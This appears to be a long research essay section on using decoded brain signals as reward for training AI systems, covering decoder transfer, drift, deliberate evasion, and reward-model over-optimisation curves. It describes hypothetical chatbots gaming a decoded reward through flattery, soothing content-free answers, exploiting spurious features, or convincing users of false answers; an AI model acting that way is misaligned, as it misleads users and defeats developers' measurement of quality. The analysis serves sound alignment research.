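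Another team tried to improve language models' moral judgement with fMRI scans that MIT researchers had collected from people reading short stories about harmful, offensive or harmless acts. The team reduced each scan to activity in 1,024 brain regions and trained four language models to predict this activity from the stories. They also trained the models on a standard set of everyday moral questions and compared them with models trained only on those questions.

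Across some 450 training runs, the brain data produced no consistent improvement. One model gained up to 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and the team called the attempt inconclusive. That seems right, because training didn't make the models' internal activity any more similar to the brain data. The models didn't learn whatever the scans contained, so the experiment can't show whether a model that did would make better moral judgements.

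The volunteers in the scanner also rated how moral each act was, from 1 to 4, by pressing a button. Training the same models on those ratings would have shown whether they learn anything from the scans that they couldn't learn from the ratings. The team adapted its code to use the ratings but never ran the comparison.

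## How well decoders hold up across people, days and situations

Most of the decoders described so far worked on the people and tasks they were trained on. Santaniello and colleagues' fNIRS decoders did about as well as guessing on new people. A decoder used for alignment would face much bigger changes. A developer might fit it to a few dozen volunteers rating a few hundred answers, then use it months later on other people reading about new subjects. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use a distribution shift. Decoders of intended speech now handle it well enough for one paralysed man to keep a full-time job. Decoders of feelings are far behind, and their errors are harder to detect.

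### What activity in a brain region tells us

Neuroscientists usually put people into a known mental state and measure their brain activity. A decoder instead infers the mental state from brain activity, which is called reverse inference. This inference can be badly wrong. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, mentions a study in which the striatum, a region linked to reward, was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding, but the striatum is active in many situations, so its activity doesn't identify reward.

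Bayes' rule shows how much we can conclude. Let M be a mental process and Z activity in a brain region. Then

P(M | Z) = P(Z | M) P(M) / [P(Z | M) P(M) + P(Z | not M) P(not M)]

What matters most is how much more often the region is active when the process is going on than when it isn't. Poldrack estimated this for Broca's area, a region long associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If we think beforehand that language is as likely as not to be involved, activity in Broca's area raises the probability to

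0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

Poldrack calls this weak evidence. If we had started at 10%, we would only get to 20%.

Activity in smaller regions was stronger evidence of language. Activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide multiplied the odds of language by 4.5, compared with only 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. This is a problem for EEG and fNIRS, the methods someone could use while chatting to an AI system, because both blur activity over centimetres.

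Modern decoders use patterns of activity across many brain locations, which can be much more selective than activity in one region. But *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports that researchers usually get high accuracy by training on a narrow set of conditions, and that there was little evidence that such decoders work in new laboratories, experiments or populations. A decoder trained only on "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" will assign one of those two labels to a user who is bored, hungry or thinking about something else.

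Poldrack also points out that behaviour has the same problem. If 90% of satisfied users and 40% of unsatisfied ones click thumbs-up, a click multiplies the odds of satisfaction by 2.25, which is about as informative as Broca's area was about language. So ambiguity alone doesn't make brain signals worse than clicks, and we have to compare how ambiguous each one is.

### Speech: accurate, and sometimes unintended

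The most accurate decoders read attempted speech from electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS who used a 256-electrode implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

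When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the best version of the system got 99.2% of the words right. In everyday use, he judged only 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences to be exactly right straight away. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% mostly right.

Sentence length and silent mouthing explain much of the apparent drop outside the laboratory. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and a single wrong word makes a sentence count as incorrect. He also came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring but lowered accuracy on the repetition test to 96.5%. If errors were independent, about 68% of 11-word sentences would be entirely correct at that rate. Tiredness, very long utterances and the older decoders he used for most of the period could explain much of the remaining difference.

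The language model contributes a lot to this accuracy. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), the man says that the decoder works much better with more context, and guesses that most of his completely wrong sentences come from very short attempts at one exact word. A language model fills gaps with what people usually say. This is fine for speech because he sees the result and can fix it. A decoder that read opinions the same way might replace an unusual opinion with a common one, and the person might never see the output to correct it.

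Attempted speech is also something a person chooses to send. The chatbot user's private "that can't be right" would be closer to inner speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with implants, including the same man. Three of them imagined saying sentences while a decoder turned their brain activity into text. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which the researchers tried with two people, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

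The researchers could decode some inner speech that volunteers hadn't meant to communicate. One volunteer memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she was memorising them, the researchers could partly decode the arrows from a speech area of her brain, apparently because she was repeating the directions to herself. They couldn't do this when she had only one arrow to remember, and the signal grew stronger when they asked her to memorise the arrows in words. Two other volunteers counted coloured shapes, and the numbers in the decoder's output tended to rise as they counted.

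But when Kunz and colleagues asked people to think in an open-ended way, for example about a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. So even a surgical implant probably could not yet turn the user's doubt about the repayments into a readable sentence.

More importantly for alignment, the same areas also responded to words that people heard or read. In one volunteer, a decoder correctly picked out which of seven words was involved 92% of the time when she heard the word, and 80% of the time when she tried to say it. So a user who reads "your plan is impressive" may produce a trace of the word "impressive" without agreeing that it is. Zander's group had the same difficulty with moral statements in their EEG study.

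Kunz and colleagues tested two ways of keeping inner speech private. In one, they trained a decoder of attempted speech on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. It learned to ignore inner speech in recordings, but they haven't tested it live. In the other, the system stayed locked until the user thought of a keyword. It handled the keyword correctly 98.75% of the time in one volunteer. Both safeguards let people choose what the system reads. A system designed to catch doubts that people don't report would have to work without that choice, or get people to give it up in advance.

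### Meaning: partial transfer between people

Other decoders try to recover the meaning of what someone hears, sees or imagines. *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (US National Institutes of Health, 2023) describes one that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues built using fMRI. After three people had each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, the decoder could roughly paraphrase a new story they heard. When a volunteer heard someone say they didn't have a driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive. It could also describe silent films in general terms, though it had never been trained on them. But a decoder trained on one person's brain activity could not decode another person's.

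A year later, Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, found a way round much of this. It works as follows:

1. Two reference volunteers listen to ten hours of stories, and the researchers train a decoder for each.
2. A new person and the reference volunteers all listen to the same shorter set of stories, or watch the same 70 minutes of silent film.
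3. The researchers fit a converter, which predicts activity at each point in a reference volunteer's brain from activity in the new person's brain.
4. The new person hears a new story. The converter translates the recording, and the reference decoders turn it into text.

Decoders transferred to a new person using 70 minutes of shared stories produced text that matched the real story 9.2 standard deviations better than chance. With silent films instead of stories, the figure was 8.3. A decoder trained on ten hours of recordings from the new person reached 15.3. The transferred decoders kept more than half of that advantage over chance with about an eighth of the recording time. But only three people took part, and the transferred decoders' results were less precise and less consistent.

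Researchers disagree about how much it helps to pool data from different people. Wang (2025) reports strong generalisation with a decoder trained on 159 people, four languages and several recording methods. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording more from each person helped more than adding people, though it had only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data each. Both findings could be true, since other people's data are most useful when there is little data from the person being decoded.

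Portable methods are even less accurate. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, a decoder using EEG and magnetic recordings picked the right word out of 50 about 20% of the time, compared with 39.5% for an earlier implant. Accuracy rose quickly when the researchers averaged several responses to the same word, which is rarely possible when someone is using a chatbot.

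The converter method also assumes that two people watching the same scene have roughly the same thing in mind, so any difference between their recordings must come from how their brains are laid out. This is much more reasonable for meaning, such as "a woman is driving a car", than for value. If one viewer loves the scene and the other hates it, the converter may learn to translate the first viewer's pleasure into the second viewer's disgust. In neuroforecasting terms, it could preserve the part of value that people share but scramble the part that is individual.

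### Pain and unpleasant feelings

Of all feelings, decoding probably works best for pain. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues applied heat to volunteers' skin and found a weighted pattern of brain activity that predicted how much it hurt. In a new group, the pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity, meaning it caught 93% of the painful cases and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. It was less accurate at separating physical pain from the distress of seeing a photograph of a former partner, with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity.

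Data from other laboratories largely confirm that the pattern transfers. In *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022) applied it to 295 people from eight studies. It tracked changes in a person's pain very well, with an effect size of 1.45 standard deviations, but was much worse at showing which people felt more pain than others (0.49). This suggests that developers should check whether an answer pleased a user more than the previous one did, and avoid comparing one user's brain with another's.

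A test with placebos is more troubling, and is one of the clearest cases of a brain signal disagreeing with self-report. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) pooled brain scans of 603 people from 20 studies. Sham treatments lowered people's pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations but lowered the brain pattern's response by only 0.08. Perhaps the volunteers felt about the same pain and reported less of it to please the researchers. Or perhaps they did hurt less, and the pattern mainly measures what the nerves deliver rather than what the person feels. Studies that found placebo effects elsewhere in the brain give some support to the second reading. Neither the pattern nor the ratings can settle the question alone, and there is no independent measure of felt pain to check them against.

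For other unpleasant feelings, decoders depend heavily on what caused the feeling. In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015) trained a decoder on people's reactions to disturbing pictures. On new people, it separated strong reactions from weak ones with 93.5% accuracy, but it hardly responded to painful heat. The researchers reasonably counted this as a success, because it showed that the decoder wasn't just measuring arousal. But the decoder would miss misery that pictures didn't cause, so a developer couldn't rely on it to tell whether an AI system was making someone miserable.

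Training on more varied experiences helps decoders hold up across situations. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) found one brain pattern that predicted unpleasantness across painful heat, painful pressure, nasty sounds and nasty pictures, and other patterns that were specific to each. Nobody knows whether the common pattern would also predict the discomfort of suspecting that a chatbot has made an arithmetic mistake.

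All of these studies used fMRI. EEG decoders lose more accuracy when applied to a new person. In *Personalizing EEG-Based Affective Models with Transfer Learning* (2016), Zheng and Lu tried to tell whether people were watching a happy, neutral or sad film clip. A standard decoder was right about 57% of the time on new people, compared with 33% for guessing. After they adapted it using unlabelled recordings from the new person, it was right 76% of the time.

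### Why it helps to be able to check the label

Speech decoders benefit from better recordings because they use electrodes inside the brain. Someone can also check whether their output is right, an advantage that doesn't depend on the electrodes.

| What researchers decode | Label used in training | How to check an output later |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech | The sentence the person was asked to say | The person reads it and corrects it |
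| Cursor movement | The target the person was asked to reach | See whether the cursor gets there |
| Meaning of a story | The words of the story | Compare the two texts |
| Pain from heat | A rating | The temperature gives a rough check |
| Emotion or value | A rating, a choice or the type of film shown | Usually, ask the person |

When a speech decoder fails on a new person, researchers know at once and can retrain it on sentences they ask the person to say. But if an emotion decoder outputs "happy" for someone watching a sad film, it may have failed, or the viewer may have found the film unintentionally funny. Researchers who use the type of film as the label will count "happy" as an error even if the viewer was amused. Published accuracy figures for emotion can therefore be too low as well as too high.

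How well a decoder transfers depends not only on whether its labels can be checked, but also on how many alternatives it must tell apart and how much people's brains have in common. Pain labels are only ratings and temperatures, yet the pain pattern transfers between laboratories better than the decoder for stories transfers between people. Heat sets off similar activity in almost everyone, whereas a story has thousands of possible meanings. Checkable labels still matter because they let people notice when a decoder fails and repair it.

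### Decoders go out of date

A decoder that works today may not work next month, even for the same person, because of changes known collectively as drift. Implanted electrodes shift slightly, and scar tissue grows around them. Neurons change which movements or sounds they respond to. The person also learns to get better results by adjusting how they try to speak or move. With an EEG cap, the electrodes sit in slightly different places each time the person puts it on.

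Suppose each extra point of satisfaction adds 2 units of activity at some electrode. A user whose satisfaction is 8 out of 10 produces 16 units, and the decoder divides by 2 to get 8. Then the electrode moves, and each point adds only 1.5 units. The user is just as satisfied but now produces 12 units, so the decoder outputs 6. The electrode would also have recorded 12 units if it hadn't moved and the user's satisfaction had fallen to 6, so we can't tell from the recording alone which happened.

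Researchers can sometimes detect that a person's brain recordings have changed. In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, two people with paralysis controlled a cursor using decoders that the researchers left unchanged, one over 142 days and the other over 28. A measure of how far the recordings had moved from their original pattern had a correlation of 0.93 with changes in cursor performance in the first person and 0.72 in the second. The measure needed no labels, and users could rely on it to decide when to recalibrate because the researchers had already checked it against performance, which they could see on the screen.

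Recalibration normally needs labels. Card and colleagues' system recalibrated its speech decoder continuously in the background, and the man usually spent a few minutes or less a day recalibrating the cursor. With this upkeep, the implant has kept working very well. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on him, gives an accuracy of 90.2% on the second day of use and 97.5% more than eight months after surgery, and later results were even better. The upkeep was essential. When the researchers fixed a fault in the background recalibration on day 412 after the operation, his everyday accuracy immediately improved.

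*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* compares two ways to recalibrate a decoder without new labels. The first infers where the user was trying to move the cursor. If the cursor wobbles across the screen and settles on an icon, the user was probably aiming at that icon all along. The method labels each earlier moment with the direction of the icon and retrains the decoder on these guesses. The second adjusts new recordings until their overall statistics match those of the old ones.

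Inferring targets worked better than the matching methods in simulations covering two months and in a month of real use by one person. In recordings spanning five years, it seemed able to keep a decoder working long term, while the matching methods appeared to build up errors because each correction started from the mistakes of the last.

Recalibrating a decoder by inferring the user's targets would be hard to do for an alignment signal, because a feeling of satisfaction has no endpoint like a cursor's final position from which to infer what the user wanted. Matching the statistics of new recordings to those of old ones would be easy, but it could erase real changes in how users feel. If a year of flattery slowly made users less satisfied, their recordings would change, and the method would treat the change as drift and remove it.

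That leaves asking people for new ratings. Each time a developer recalibrates the decoder this way, any bias in the new ratings enters the decoder. Developers would therefore have to keep collecting honest labels under careful conditions for as long as the decoder was in use, rather than collecting them once, which had looked like the best way to avoid biased ratings.

### Can people fool a decoder?

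Advocates of brain data often say that it is hard to fake, and two studies partly support this, though their volunteers had no reason to hide anything. Zander's volunteers steered a cursor without knowing it, so they could hardly have been faking. Kunz and colleagues' volunteers revealed numbers they were only counting to themselves.

Tang, Huth and colleagues asked volunteers to resist decoding while they listened to a story, either by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story. According to NIH, the decoder could then no longer reproduce the story they were hearing. The volunteers needed no training or special skill to do this. This suggests that a decoder might also fail when people are distracted by accident, such as when a tired rater plans dinner while reading a chatbot's answer.

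Lie detection is a harder test because people have a motive to fool the machine. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) showed volunteers a series of dates, including their own birthday, and had them deny that any was special. fMRI identified the liars with 100% accuracy from their stronger brain response to the birthday. Accuracy fell to 33% when volunteers were taught to perform small hidden actions on seeing some of the other dates, which made those dates meaningful too.

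People in both experiments hid something, but neither experiment shows that a person can make a decoder give a particular false answer, such as "very satisfied", which would be more useful to a rater who wants to please an employer. This may well be possible, since anyone can think of something pleasant while reading a bad answer, but that is a guess. If raters could learn to influence the decoder, it would be a serious problem for schemes like Krajbich and colleagues' fines, because lying might become profitable again.

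People can also give away more than they realise. Tang and Huth point out that someone who agreed to watch silent films in a scanner might not expect researchers to use those recordings to decode language. People who don't know how decoding works can find it hard to guard against, even if those who do can easily spoil the signal.

### Reward models trained on text have the same weakness

The existing method, training models on ratings, also has trouble with new situations. Donoso argues that models trained this way are often misaligned when a situation is new or ambiguous, and takes this as a reason to try brain data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues found that a reward model became less accurate when prompts or answers differed from its training data, and that unfamiliar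 answers did more harm than unfamiliar prompts.

Live brain recordings have an advantage over a reward model on unfamiliar topics, but so do button presses, because in both cases a person reads and understands the answer. A reward model that wasn't trained on business plans has to assess an answer about one without that help. A brain decoder only has to recognise the person's reaction. If reactions look alike across topics, the decoder may work on topics it wasn't trained on, as Xu and colleagues' error decoder did when they moved it from one simple game to another. A button would work just as well for business plans as for poems.

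The advantage also disappears once developers train a reward model to predict the brain responses, which they would need to do to score millions of answers. That model would, like other reward models, be less reliable on unfamiliar text. The responses it learned from would also vary with the person, the day and the position of the cap. A written sentence such as "Your repayments add up" is the same on every computer, although people may disagree about whether it is true.

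Correcting errors also takes less work with text. Suppose a developer finds that a reward model gives high scores to loan plans that ignore compound interest. An accountant can mark a few hundred such answers in a few days, and the developer can add them to the training data. To correct a neural decoder, the developer would have to bring volunteers back, fit the caps, show them the answers and still have the accountant identify the wrong ones. Donoso accepts that brain data is expensive and inconsistent compared with text, and proposes saving it for the few training steps where it would add most. Someone would first have to show that decoded reactions stay accurate on unfamiliar answers where ratings become inaccurate, and nobody has made that comparison yet.

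## What happens when a system optimises for a decoded response

A shifted electrode or an unfamiliar topic causes accidental errors in a decoder. Training an AI system on the decoder's output adds another kind of error, because training searches for whatever scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because some feature of it inflates the score, and a more thorough search finds more answers of both kinds. This Goodhart effect made the ratings in Wen and colleagues' experiment less reliable, and it could make brain signals less reliable too.

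None of the experiments described so far optimised hard for a decoded brain signal. The agents were simple, and the one language model that learned to write from EEG was tiny by current standards. The best evidence comes from two neighbouring fields. AI researchers have measured what happens when they optimise hard against reward models trained on text, and neuroscientists have searched for the images and sentences that produce the strongest brain responses.

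### Where a high score can come from

A decoded reward reaches the AI system through a chain of steps:

value → brain activity → recording → decoder output → predicted output

The last step is the reward model's prediction of what the decoder would output, which developers would need for most training answers. In the loan example, the chatbot's bad answer could get a high score at any of the four arrows:

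1. The chatbot calls the plan impressive and the user is pleased. The pleasure is real, but the repayments are still wrong.
2. The chatbot makes a joke and the user smiles. Some of the voltage from the facial muscles gets through the cleaning and looks like satisfaction.
3. The decoder has learned that a certain rhythm accompanies satisfaction. The same rhythm also grows when people relax, so soothing answers with no content score well.
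4. In the reward model's training data, people happened to be satisfied with answers that contained tables. The reward model now gives a high score to any answer with a table.

The chatbot doesn't have to intend any of this, because training favours a high score whatever its cause. The self-driving agent in Zhuang and colleagues' study was exposed to the fourth problem because it learned to avoid scenes for which a network predicted a strong EEG response. It could have done so by driving calmly or by finding dangerous scenes for which the network wrongly predicted a weak response. Researchers can also make EEG decoders fail by adding small, specially designed disturbances to the signal, though an AI system could do this only if it had access to the recording.

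### The over-optimisation curve

The standard measurements of this problem date from the GPT-3 era. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. This would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

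The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To express how much optimisation this is, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed the curve

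R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the errors in the reward model eat into the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain develops like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 (the peak) |
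| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

These values of α and β are only illustrative, and nobody could generate enough answers to reach the last two rows. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. With a worse reward model, β is larger and the gain peaks much sooner. If β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers.

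The reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady improvement both before and after the peak.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

It used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the same value of d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

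### Why noise alone does not reverse the gain

EEG is notoriously noisy, and it would be natural to blame any failure of a decoded reward on the noise. But Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise can't explain a fall in the true reward. Suppose the score is the true reward X plus unrelated noise Z, both following a bell curve and averaging zero. Then an answer with score s has an expected true reward of

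s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has four times the variance of the true reward, each extra point of score corresponds to an expected gain of only a fifth of a point in true reward. Training on such a score is very inefficient, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. This agrees with the earlier finding that agents could learn from decoders that were often wrong.

The result depends on the noise having no large outliers, and EEG noise often has them. Suppose one reader in a hundred clenches their jaw at the wrong moment, and this adds more to the score than any difference between answers could. Out of 1,000 answers, about ten will be scored while the reader's jaw is clenched, and the winner will be one of those ten, even though the developer paid for a choice among all 1,000. Averaging over several readers would help only if the clenching is random.

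Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a different cause, which is that optimisation produces answers unlike the ordinary ones the reward model was trained on, and the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A decoder could learn a similar rule about a brain rhythm.

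More data delays the decline. In these experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Brain datasets are often smaller, and Harada and Oseki's comparison with human ratings, for example, used about 500 pairs. The threshold applies to one family of text models and may be different for a decoder, but it gives an idea of the scale.

The curve probably understates the problem for real people. The experiments used a model as the true reward, so they measured only how well a reward model copies its labels. Gao and colleagues note that their setup left out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. For a decoded reward, that gap includes the first arrow in the chain, from value to brain activity.

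### What later work confirmed and revised

Later research supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), theorists have since shown that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods related to best-of-n sampling.

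The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

So the smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M from about 7 to about 14, which raises the limit on the gain by a factor of √2, or 41%. The rule fitted very well in tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, although for the smallest reward models tested, a formula with log M in place of its square root did about equally well.

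This is mixed news for brain data. With a thousand times fewer comparisons, a developer still gets about 70% of the achievable gain, but can safely optimise less. The theoretical limit is about log M or less, where M is the number of comparisons, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons should stop at roughly half the KL divergence that a million would allow.

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the true preference, and the rule still held. The classifier for factual errors in the study by Zander's group had about the same error rate. However, the wrong labels in Aouad's test were mostly for pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, whereas a decoder that responds to flattery would make its mistakes on pairs where the difference matters. The labels also came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule with human preferences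 or brain recordings.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. This can happen, for instance, if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the language model currently writes, which leaves little to learn from. So even a brain decoder that was more accurate than ratings might not train a better system.

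### Images that drive neurons

To optimise for a brain response, researchers usually build an encoding model, the reverse of a decoder. It takes an image or a sentence and predicts how strongly some part of the brain will respond. A reward model trained to predict decoded reactions to a chatbot's answers would do a very similar job.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used such models to control neurons in monkeys. They recorded from V4, a region in the middle of the visual system, and built an encoding model for each recording site from a neural network trained to recognise objects. They then showed the monkeys computer-generated images that the models predicted would produce extreme activity. The images pushed activity at the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers also tried to set the activity of every site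 in a small population independently. This worked better than in any earlier attempt, but not perfectly.

"Naturally occurring" has a narrow meaning here. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, explains that the natural-looking set consisted of 640 grey pictures of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, placed on random backgrounds. Some photograph outside the set might have driven the same sites just as hard, but of the images tested, those that drove them hardest were synthetic patterns that a monkey would never see in the wild.

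Carlos Ponce and colleagues published a related experiment on the same day. Williams reports in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons* that they recorded from monkeys' brain cells while showing the monkeys computer-generated images, then used the recordings to generate new images that excited the cells more. They optimised the cells' real response, so errors in an encoding model could not mislead the search, a difference that matters for alignment.

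A later study with the same approach, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, describes the procedure in detail. Each image appears for a tenth of a second, and the neuron's firing rate just afterwards becomes the image's score. An optimiser uses the scores to propose the next batch of images, and the cycle repeats. This is training directly from neural feedback, with no rating, label or decoder in between. The process produces an image that the neuron responds to strongly, regardless of whether the monkey likes it.

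### Sentences that drive the language network

In people, the clearest result comes from Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. The language network is a set of regions, mostly on the left side of the brain, that respond when people read or listen to language. The experiment went as follows:

1. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner.
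2. The researchers trained an encoding model to predict the network's average response to a sentence from the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL.
3. They ran the encoding model on about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest.
4. Three new people read these 500 sentences, mixed in with the original 1,000.

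The chosen sentences shifted brain responses in the intended directions in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. High-scoring sentences produced a response 85.7% stronger than the original sentences did, and low-scoring ones a response 97.5% weaker. When the researchers showed the sentences in blocks of one type to four other people, the differences were smaller, at 12.9% stronger and 56.6% weaker. Such percentages can look large when the starting response is small. In the first test, the high-scoring sentences were only 0.27 standard deviations above the originals, and the low-scoring ones 0.29 below. The effect was reliable as an average over hundreds of sentences, but a single sentence could not be counted on to show it.

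The low-scoring sentences are ordinary and easy to picture, such as "We were sitting on the couch." The high-scoring ones are very odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes."

To find out why, Tuckute and colleagues had thousands of people online rate the sentences and compared the ratings with the brain responses. The network responded more to sentences that were surprising or sounded uncommon. It responded most to sentences in the middle of the range for grammar and plausibility. A normal sentence is easy to process and a jumble of words offers nothing to process, so a sentence that almost makes sense requires the most processing. More positive sentences produced slightly weaker responses.

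Nobody has proposed using the language network as a measure of approval. But if a developer noticed that it responds more when people read text that demands their attention, and rewarded a chatbot for raising that response, this evidence suggests the chatbot would drift towards broken English.

Choosing 250 sentences out of 1.8 million is considerable optimisation. It keeps one in 7,200, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.9, compared with 10 in the largest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues. The encoding model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured responses across all 1,500 sentences. Noise in the scans and differences between people would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.62.

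The researchers also tried a second method, which worked less well than searching through existing sentences. A computer started with a random sentence and changed it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. When two people read the edited sentences, the ones designed to drive the network produced a response 57% stronger than the originals, but the ones designed to suppress it failed to. Tuckute and colleagues suspect this is because many of the edited sentences had become something like lists of words, which the encoding model had never been trained on.

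### Failures of the decoder and failures of the brain

The two outcomes in that study illustrate a distinction that the rest of the argument depends on.

The model predicted that the edited sentences would produce a weak response in the network, but they failed to suppress it. This was a measurement failure, as are muscle signals mistaken for satisfaction and reward models that favour tables. All three are failures of the decoder, if that term includes the recording and any model that predicts it. Perfect reading of the brain would eliminate them.

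The high score for "Turin loves me not, nor will." was about right as a prediction. The sentence did tend to produce a strong response, and a perfect scanner would have recorded one. Anyone who wanted good sentences would still be disappointed, because the brain's response is a poor measure of good writing, and better technology can't change that. The images that Ponce and colleagues evolved are a clearer example, since they were selected using the responses of real neurons rather than predictions.

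A developer can tell the cases apart with two checks. The first is to measure how people's brains respond to high-scoring answers. If the response is weaker than predicted, the decoder or the reward model is at fault. If it is as strong as predicted, the second check is to compare the answers with an outside criterion, such as arithmetic for the loan plan. If the repayments are wrong, the answer has exploited the brain.

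An advocate of brain data can reply that this is too weak a test, because the language network and V4 don't represent what people want. A perfect decoder could read not only pleasure and attention but also whether the user believes the repayments are correct, so a flattering answer that left the user doubtful would score badly. This is a good reply for users who notice something wrong. But a system rewarded for making users believe its answer is correct will learn to be convincing, and being right is only one way to convince people. If it convinced them of something false, as happened to many of Wen and colleagues' judges, even a perfect reading of their beliefs would reward it.

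The regions that matter for value may also be harder to drive than those tested so far. Martin Schrimpf, who worked on the language study, told Quanta Magazine in *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* that researchers are still far from influencing activity related to decision-making or general memory. He would like to use optimised stimuli to treat depression and help people with dyslexia. He also agreed that legislation has not caught up with what is already possible.

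Researchers have started applying this approach to emotion. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that Bashivan's team was extending its method to a visual region that feeds into the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, with mood disorders as a possible use. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* later described how to generate images that strongly activate encoding models of the amygdala. These images may or may not strongly activate a real amygdala, as the edited sentences showed for the language network.

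These regions are hard to drive today, largely because nobody has an accurate model of how they respond to complicated material such as a conversation. A developer who wanted to train a chatbot on people's valuation signals would have to build that model first, and would then have the main tool for driving the signals. The current difficulty therefore offers little protection for an alignment signal.

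### Limiting the optimisation

The most direct remedy is to stop optimising before the true reward peaks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward available at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

To stop at the peak, a developer needs a criterion from outside the decoder, because the decoder's output keeps rising past that point. Aouad and colleagues' rule gives a rough limit based on the amount of data. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a reward model before use by testing how well its highest scores match reality, because optimisation selects those scores. The audit needs independent ground truth.

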